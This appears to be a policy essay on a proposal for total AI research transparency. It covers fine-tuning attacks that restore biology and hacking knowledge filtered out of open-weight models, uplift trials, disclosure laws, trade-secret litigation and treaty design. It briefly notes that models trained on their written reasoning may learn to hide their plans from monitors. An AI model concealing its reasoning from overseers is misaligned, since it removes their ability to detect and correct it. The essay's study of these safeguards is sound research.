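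The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent, and used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. An attacker who used 1% of the original training compute, a normal amount for fine-tuning, could train on about 18 times as many tokens as this attack did. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run a short attack can easily run a longer one. They think good data would be the bottleneck, because collecting even the harmless dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000.

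A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use knowledge it lacks if a user or a search tool supplies it. When the researchers gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well. Adding a technique that scrambles the model's internal processing of the subject prevented this, but none of the models withstood supplied text combined with fine-tuning.

How much this helps an attacker depends on what the supplied text contains. If it includes the whole answer, the attacker hardly needs the model. The danger comes from a model capable enough to combine scattered pieces of information and correct a user's mistakes, which these small models could not do well. Nobody yet knows whether filtering would still work for a model that can infer the missing facts.

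OpenAI's experience suggests that limited changes to training data are not enough to reduce a model's biological ability. For gpt-oss, the company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar closed model trained without the halving and found no noticeable loss of biological ability.

Later studies have produced mixed results. In December 2025, researchers working with Anthropic described a way to train a model so that its knowledge of a chosen subject is confined to a small set of weights, which the developer can then delete. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as after a standard method for making models forget, but the researchers tested only very small models. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) examined Evo 2, an open model of DNA whose developers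 had left viruses that infect people out of its training data. Further training restored part of the missing ability, although the model's predictions remained weak.

Filtering also suits biology much better than hacking. Dangerous biological knowledge comes from a fairly small group of documents, but a model learns to attack software mostly by learning to program, and a developer can't remove programming skill without ruining the product. And filtering can't help with weights that people already have, because it requires a new main training run.

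### Trials with real people

A model can do well on written biology questions and still be of little use to someone working in a laboratory. The most direct way to test whether AI helps with laboratory work is to give some people access to it, let others use only the internet, and compare what they achieve.

Early trials found that language models gave people little help in planning biological attacks. In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but these gains could have been due to chance. The same month, RAND reported no significant effect on attack plans written by small teams. By May 2025, an Anthropic trial had found a larger effect. People using the internet alone scored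 25% on a written plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The trials used different tests, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the models had become more helpful.

In two trials from 2026, how much AI helped novices depended on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as those without it. The research organisation Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and gave them a series of tasks related to work with viruses. Of the group with AI, 5.2% finished the core series, compared with 6.6% of the group with the internet alone.

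Those percentages amount to four people and five people, so the trial could only have detected a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. Across all the tasks, AI multiplied the chance of success by an estimated 1.4, but the data are consistent with anything from a small reduction to a multiple of about 2.6. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It doesn't rule out that they helped a few people substantially, and a biological attack may require only a few people.

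The laboratory trial is a reason to discount open-weight models' high scores on written tests, including the 2025 results for the altered gpt-oss. But such trials take months to run and publish, and the best open models are now considerably more capable than the closed models Active Site's participants used.

Hacking depends less on what the user can do, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself and a computer can check whether it worked. Lee's tests on Firefox are therefore closer to real use than any written biology test, although an attacker would still have to choose targets, reach them and avoid getting caught.

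### How much margin would be enough

All of these studies tested techniques that existed at the time. Plan A's disputed assumption is about techniques nobody has found yet, so no test can confirm it. A good test can estimate how far a model's strongest altered version falls below the threshold, and so how much capability later techniques could add before the model reached it.

Suppose this margin is M, meaning that the altered model would need the equivalent of M times as much training compute to become dangerous. If new techniques improve a finished model by a factor of g each year, the altered model becomes dangerous after log M / log g years.

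| Yearly improvement (g) | A margin of 10 lasts | A margin of 100 lasts | Margin needed for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 11.4 years | 58 |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | About 1,000 |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | About 59,000 |

Nobody has measured g for models whose main training is over. A single technique has often improved models as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so one important discovery could eliminate a margin of 10. But the improvements may run out, because what a model learned in its main training limits how much later training can add. If future techniques could add a factor of 100 at most, a model with a margin of 100 would stay below the threshold permanently. The table also assumes that the threshold stays fixed and that general progress translates into dangerous ability, and neither is certain.

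By this measure, the leading open-weight models have no margin in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 matched a model that OpenAI treated as High, and GLM-5.3 is better. If general ability is a good predictor of ability in biology, they have little or no margin there either, and nobody has published the kind of worst-case test that could show otherwise. A developer who wanted a margin of even 10 would have had to stop releasing weights well before this generation.

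Older and smaller models are probably safer, but by an unknown amount. The altered gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks in 2025. That score might mean that the model was very far from succeeding, or that it kept failing at one step that a later technique could fix. Very weak models are more likely to be safe, because they learned too little for fine-tuning to bring out dangerous abilities.

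Researchers could repeat OpenAI's worst-case test on gpt-oss with the best methods of late 2026 and see how far the scores have risen since August 2025. Doing this every year for several old models would produce an estimate of g. It would probably cost a few million dollars at most, which is little compared with what depends on the answer. The tests would measure only past progress, so they would not reveal a sudden breakthrough of the kind Byrnes expects until it happened.

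The danger from an open-weight model can also fade faster in cybersecurity than in biology. Defenders can use frontier models to find and fix software flaws before old open models can exploit them. Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview for this purpose, and Fasano and colleagues say they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An open model that is dangerous today may be much less so once people have fixed the flaws it can find, provided the fixes reach users quickly. Vaccines and treatments, the closest biological equivalent of software updates, take far longer to develop and distribute. An open-weight model that can help someone make a biological weapon would stay dangerous for much longer, so biology needs the larger margin even though it has had fewer public tests.

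## Whether the policy could be adopted, verified and enforced

AI companies now decide what outsiders may learn about their research, even when they cooperate with an outside review. Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's Frontier Risk Report in 2026, writes in Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify each question in advance, so the team needed to know what argument it wanted to make before it had seen the evidence. METR could ask whether any company used neuralese, and all four said they did not, but it had little chance of finding a problem that nobody had thought to ask about.

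The companies answered with official statements, and their redactions meant that only a small group could see the answers for months. In a related exercise, one METR employee tested a company's defences from the inside and had to hide his progress from his own manager for three weeks. When METR could discuss the report with more people, those people raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

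Under total research transparency, outsiders could have followed any lead and discussed it with anyone from the first day. They could also have enforced vague promises. Many companies say they will not put "too much training pressure" on a model's written reasoning, because a model that learns to make its reasoning look good may stop revealing its plans. Several have since reported training on that reasoning by accident. If the training code were public, researchers at rival companies could spot such a mistake during the training run.

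Cotra makes a strong case against questionnaires, but a weaker one for showing everything to the public. Auditors with free access inside a company could also follow leads, though they could not discuss their thinking openly with outsiders. Cotra expects the world to settle for something like such auditors, and wants to place more METR staff inside companies.

### What companies have to disclose in December 2026

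California's SB 53 was the first American law to require safety disclosures from developers of frontier models. According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish its release date, its intended uses and summaries of their risk assessments. They don't have to publish algorithms, code or failed experiments.

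The most sensitive reports are confidential. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident. The public can't obtain either report through the state's public records law. People outside government therefore learn least about unreleased models, which total research transparency would expose during training.

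New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will send the state's financial regulator summaries of internal risks every three months and may redact trade secrets from what they publish. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that a system card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, is enough if it contains the required items, so a company that already publishes one may have little to add.

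The European Union's code of practice of July 2025, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, asks for more information about methods. Companies that sign it record a model's architecture, size, training compute and main design choices, but they give most of this to the EU's AI Office in confidence, on request. The Act also requires a public summary of the training data.

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on auditors, which six companies have agreed to hire by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Company boards will review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). None of the commitments with a deadline requires a company to publish those reports.

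| Arrangement | What the public sees | What others see in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments | State officials: internal-use risks, incidents |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same | State officials: much the same |
| EU code and AI Act | Summary of training data, some safety summaries | AI Office: architecture, compute, design choices, full safety reports |
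| White House accord | Announced plans for safety controls | Company boards: auditors' reports |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, experiments and results | Nobody may view the weights or a significant part of the training data directly |

Governments could reach filtered transparency by gradually giving auditors and officials more access. Requiring companies to publish the research itself would take a new law, and in the United States companies would challenge that law in court.

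### Paying for trade secrets

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data before they could sell a product. Monsanto objected when the agency gained the power to use the company's data in judging rivals' products and to release some of it to the public.

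The outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so Monsanto could claim compensation if the agency disclosed trade secrets submitted in those years. After 1978 the company knew that the agency might disclose its data and submitted them anyway in exchange for permission to sell, so it had no right to compensation.

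A transparency law could make the same distinction. The government would probably have to pay for methods that companies had developed in secret before the law. For later research, it could make publication a condition of using a research campus. Courts don't always accept such conditions, though. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' ingredient lists public. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that permission to sell raisins was not a special benefit that the government could trade for a share of the crop. The Court contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides, and that contrast helps a government defend the condition if it licenses frontier training because the training is dangerous.

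Compensating companies for their existing secrets might cost less than it sounds, because AI secrets don't last long. Consider again the discovery worth 10 million dollars a month, which rivals can copy three months after publication. If they would otherwise have needed 12 months to find it, publication costs the owner 90 million dollars. If they would have needed only five months, as with some recent advances, it costs 20 million. A hundred such secrets would cost between 2 and 9 billion dollars. A company that thought its methods would soon lead to superintelligence would ask for far more, and a court would have no market price to check the claim against.

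Elon Musk's company xAI has already sued over a much smaller demand than total transparency. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest on its face, but xAI sued three days before it took effect. The company argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public" (*xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, Bloomberg Government, 2025).

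In March 2026 a federal court found that xAI was unlikely to win its takings claim as the company had presented it. The court accepted that datasets and details about them could be trade secrets, but criticized xAI for arguing in general and abstract terms, according to the ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, and that the court left room for a better-supported claim. A company ordered to publish its training code could easily support its claim by pointing to the exact files and what they cost to develop. California's early success is therefore weak evidence that total research transparency would survive a legal challenge.

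### Forcing companies to speak and forbidding them to

xAI also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports. American courts usually require a very strong reason before a government may force anyone to speak. They are more lenient when a business has to give customers plain facts about what it sells, a rule that comes from *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. A brief filed in July 2026 in the appeal, *XAI LLC v Bonta* (2026), argues that summaries of training data belong in this category. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) defends the law partly because it would help consumers and citizens make informed decisions.

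That defence would hardly cover a company's failed experiments, which few customers need to see. The government would have to rely on public safety or national security instead, and a court applying the stricter test would ask whether a narrower rule, such as filtered transparency, could achieve the same end. The government would have to show that confidential auditors are not enough, and Cotra's account of what small, silenced groups miss could be useful evidence.

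A law against publishing research would be open to challenge in the United States, where courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional. In 1979 the government did persuade a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that stopped him from publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel agreed that such code was protected speech. The full court withdrew that ruling in order to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules.

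The United States restricts technical information in some narrow fields through secrecy laws for patents and nuclear weapons. Machine learning is a much larger field, and much of its research comes from universities. Governments can regulate chips more freely, since limiting how many someone may use for an experiment doesn't restrict what they may say.

China's government faces no comparable obstacle in its courts. This could make a deal lopsided, because an American court might strike down the publication rule after Chinese companies had complied. A treaty would also need the votes of two thirds of the Senate, and even a ratified treaty can't override the First or Fifth Amendment.

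### Those with the most to lose

The leading companies and the leading country would lose the most. Cotra admits that the rule would require "strong-arming the world's most powerful companies" and persuading the United States to give up much of its lead over China. Another large part of the American lead comes from chips, which Plan A would also restrict.

China might refuse too. A critic of the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that it will decide the future. China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies, so its government may see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. A Plan A author replied that whoever is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, and that if China caught up, the United States would want one more than China did. But China would also want a deal less than it had before,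 so the two governments are probably most likely to agree when neither is sure who will win.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, collected other doubts in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. One commentator quoted there thinks China might accept equality with the United States but would never accept a deal that preserved American superiority. Total research transparency would spread the leading developers' algorithms, so it might make the deal more attractive to China but less attractive to Americans.

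Mowshowitz answers that such agreements often look hopeless until circumstances change. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, few people would have predicted months of lockdowns and trillions of dollars in government payments. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests agreeing on triggers now, such as unemployment above 25%, and becoming much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Sceptics could accept this because they don't expect the triggers to occur. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have quickly crossed earlier red lines in AI, almost without noticing.

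A sudden emergency is also a bad time to design a publication rule, because governments could count chips and send inspectors sooner than they could set up databases, narrow channels and compensation. That would favour starting with filtered transparency.

### Deciding what to ban

The critic of the AI Futures Project calls Plan A only half a deal. The plan details how the two governments would watch each other's chips, but not how they would decide what to prohibit. In the scenario, nations ban a practice when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe. When regulators disagree about continual learning, the two presidents threaten and shout until they reach an agreement. The critic thinks a treaty should replace such contests with a procedure, as the World Trade Organization was meant to do for trade disputes.

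The missing procedure matters more because Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat under which each side could destroy the other's AI data centres if it accepted the loss of its own. Radar can show whether a nuclear attack has begun, but the warning about AI would come from experts who often disagree. A government might also use the threat for unrelated reasons, for example because its economy depended less on chips.

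A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and considers even an unstructured deal better than the present situation. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing, since each would give its rival the power to damage its economy.

An AI treaty could adapt the voting rule in the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Countries can tighten the protocol's existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. An AI treaty could require the consent of both the United States and China, along with a majority of the other members. The two could still deadlock, so the most important choice would be whether a disputed method is banned or allowed by default. If it stayed banned until both agreed to allow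 it, either government could stop a line of research without threatening anyone.

Such a default would control what companies do on the campuses. It wouldn't help with open-weight models once the early results were public, so the decision would have to be made before publication, at least for methods that work on a finished model.

### Publication after a change of mind

Governments could stop total research transparency at any time, but they could not take back what had already been published. A government worried about this could start by delaying publication by six months, then shorten the delay if nothing went wrong. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Romeo Dean estimates, a six-month delay would keep the public about a factor of three behind. Regulators would have some time to withhold a dangerous method, and rivals would still see most results fairly soon.

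Secrecy can also cause irreversible harm. If a company hides a flaw in a model or trains it to serve a few people's interests, outsiders may learn of it too late to act. The paper presents this as a greater concern than leaks. Still, a government can end secrecy in a day by publishing its records, so this reply does not defeat the argument for starting cautiously.

One commenter on Plan A fears that, if the deal collapsed, the world would go from a position in which Anthropic might build superintelligence to one in which dozens of developers might. If each developer that tries has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the combined risk is about 14% with three developers and about 64% with twenty. The real figure for twenty could be lower, because developers using the same published methods would tend to succeed or fail together, and some would lack the chips.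 It could also be higher, because developers with no lead over one another would have little room to slow down for safety.

The authors would reply that starting from equal positions makes it harder for one company or government to seize power, and that they would want the extra data centres destroyed if the deal broke down. This would slow everyone, but only if both governments did it in the middle of a crisis. The published algorithms would still remain, and each surviving chip would be worth more than before.

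### Restricting research instead

The commenter who would restrict publication by law wants roughly the reverse of Plan A. Only researchers with security clearances would see advanced work, and passing it to anyone else would be a serious crime. The commenter takes US limits on what experts may publish about military radar, in place since the Second World War, as proof that long-lasting restrictions are feasible. The aim would be to delay dangerous advances. If a very efficient algorithm would let many people build superhuman AI on modest hardware, as Steven Byrnes fears, every year without it is valuable.

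The main objection is that if American and Chinese officials were in each other's laboratories, either government could secretly run any algorithm discovered there. The commenter concedes most of this, and puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only those two governments had such an algorithm. In the commenter's view, keeping it from everyone else would only buy time for some unforeseen rescue. The 95% figure is a personal guess with no model behind it, and someone less pessimistic would worry more about two governments secretly holding so much power.

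A Plan A author was open to stricter limits if the political will appeared, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The commenter answered that the evidence of danger has been available for years and has failed to convince the sceptics. The commenter underrates how specific the evidence needs to be, because someone who already accepts that AI is dangerous still has to decide whether a particular training method is safe enough.

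The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in 2025 that would restrict chips and research. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips would have to place it under monitoring. The treaty would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. To detect banned research, inspectors would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

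This deals better with the worry about two secretive governments, because neither could easily hide enough chips to exploit a discovery. But the chip limits would do little about open-weight models. The s1 team used exactly 16 H100 chips for 26 minutes, and Nvidia's much longer ProRL experiment used very roughly 2×10^22 operations, a fifth of MIRI's limit on further training. So protection against new fine-tuning methods would depend on the research ban, the part that inspectors would find hardest to check and American courts would be most likely to reject.

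### Catching a company that hides research

Total research transparency has a similar weak point, because small experiments would be easy to hide. Inspectors can compare the hours that a company's chips were running with the experiments it has recorded. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If 1% of those were unaccounted for, the company would have 720,000 chip-hours a month for hidden work. A main training run the size of Qwen2.5's would take about 2.4 million chip-hours at typical efficiency, so hiding one this way would take more than three months. But the s1 fine-tuning took only about 7 chip-hours, so the company could hide 100,000 experiments of that size in a month.

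A company could also run its experiments elsewhere, since 16 chips fit in an office, or avoid writing down its best ideas. Compute records would therefore reveal new architectures and large training runs much more reliably than methods that improve a finished model with little compute. For open-weight models, this failure would be partly welcome, because people who download a model can't improve it with a method that is kept secret. But the company would still have a reason to race for such methods, and honest rivals would be at a disadvantage.

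Penalties would have to be large. In the running example, a company gains 90 million dollars by hiding a discovery for 12 months. If it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, only a fine above 900 million dollars would deter it. California can fine a developer at most 1 million dollars for each violation of SB 53. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be about 2 billion dollars for a company with the annualized revenue that Anthropic reached in August 2026. Suspension from the research campus might deter a company more than a fine, because it would lose its chips while its rivals kept working.

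Insiders are the best hope of finding small secrets. SB 53 already protects some employees who report serious dangers, and a publication law could add rewards for those who report hidden research. Researchers change jobs often, so a company could never be sure that a method known to twenty people would stay hidden. Whistleblowers would help less with a covert government project, because they could go to prison for speaking up.

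### Discoveries that nobody should publish yet

Total transparency would be harder to justify for some discoveries. Suppose a company, while testing an unreleased model, finds a mathematical weakness in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Publishing the details would help attackers before anyone could replace the weak algorithms, so the company would have good reason to tell its government first and withhold its methods.

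A rule limited to algorithms and training code would not cover a security weakness found by an AI model, because the finding is not a method for training AI. But Plan A would also let the public request the written reasoning of AI systems on a research campus. If the model found the weakness there, anyone could ask for the steps that led to it, and a way to attack other people's computers would go into a free online database even though the model's weights stayed safe.

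The proposal has room for an exception, since it already keeps a small amount of sensitive information secret. The exception could follow the practice of security researchers, who commonly tell a software maker about a flaw and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that users can install a fix first. The delay for a cryptographic weakness would have to be much longer, because replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government networks takes years. Another company's model might find the same weakness before the delay ended.

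The harder problem is to stop companies from calling their most profitable methods dangerous to avoid publishing them. SB 53's redaction rule offers a start. Under a similar rule, a company would announce that it had withheld something, describe it in general terms and keep the original. Auditors from both countries could then read the original and set a date for its release. The flu researchers' experience in 2012 suggests that governments should choose those auditors, and set up a way to share withheld material with them, in advance.

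The same exception could cover a cheap fine-tuning method that would make existing open-weight models dangerous. But someone would have to recognise the danger before the method became public, and total research transparency makes experiments public while they are still running. Reviewers would need at least a short delay for all post-training research, because they could not know in advance which experiment would matter. For the methods that worry critics most, the rule would then work much like filtered transparency, with publication normally following review.
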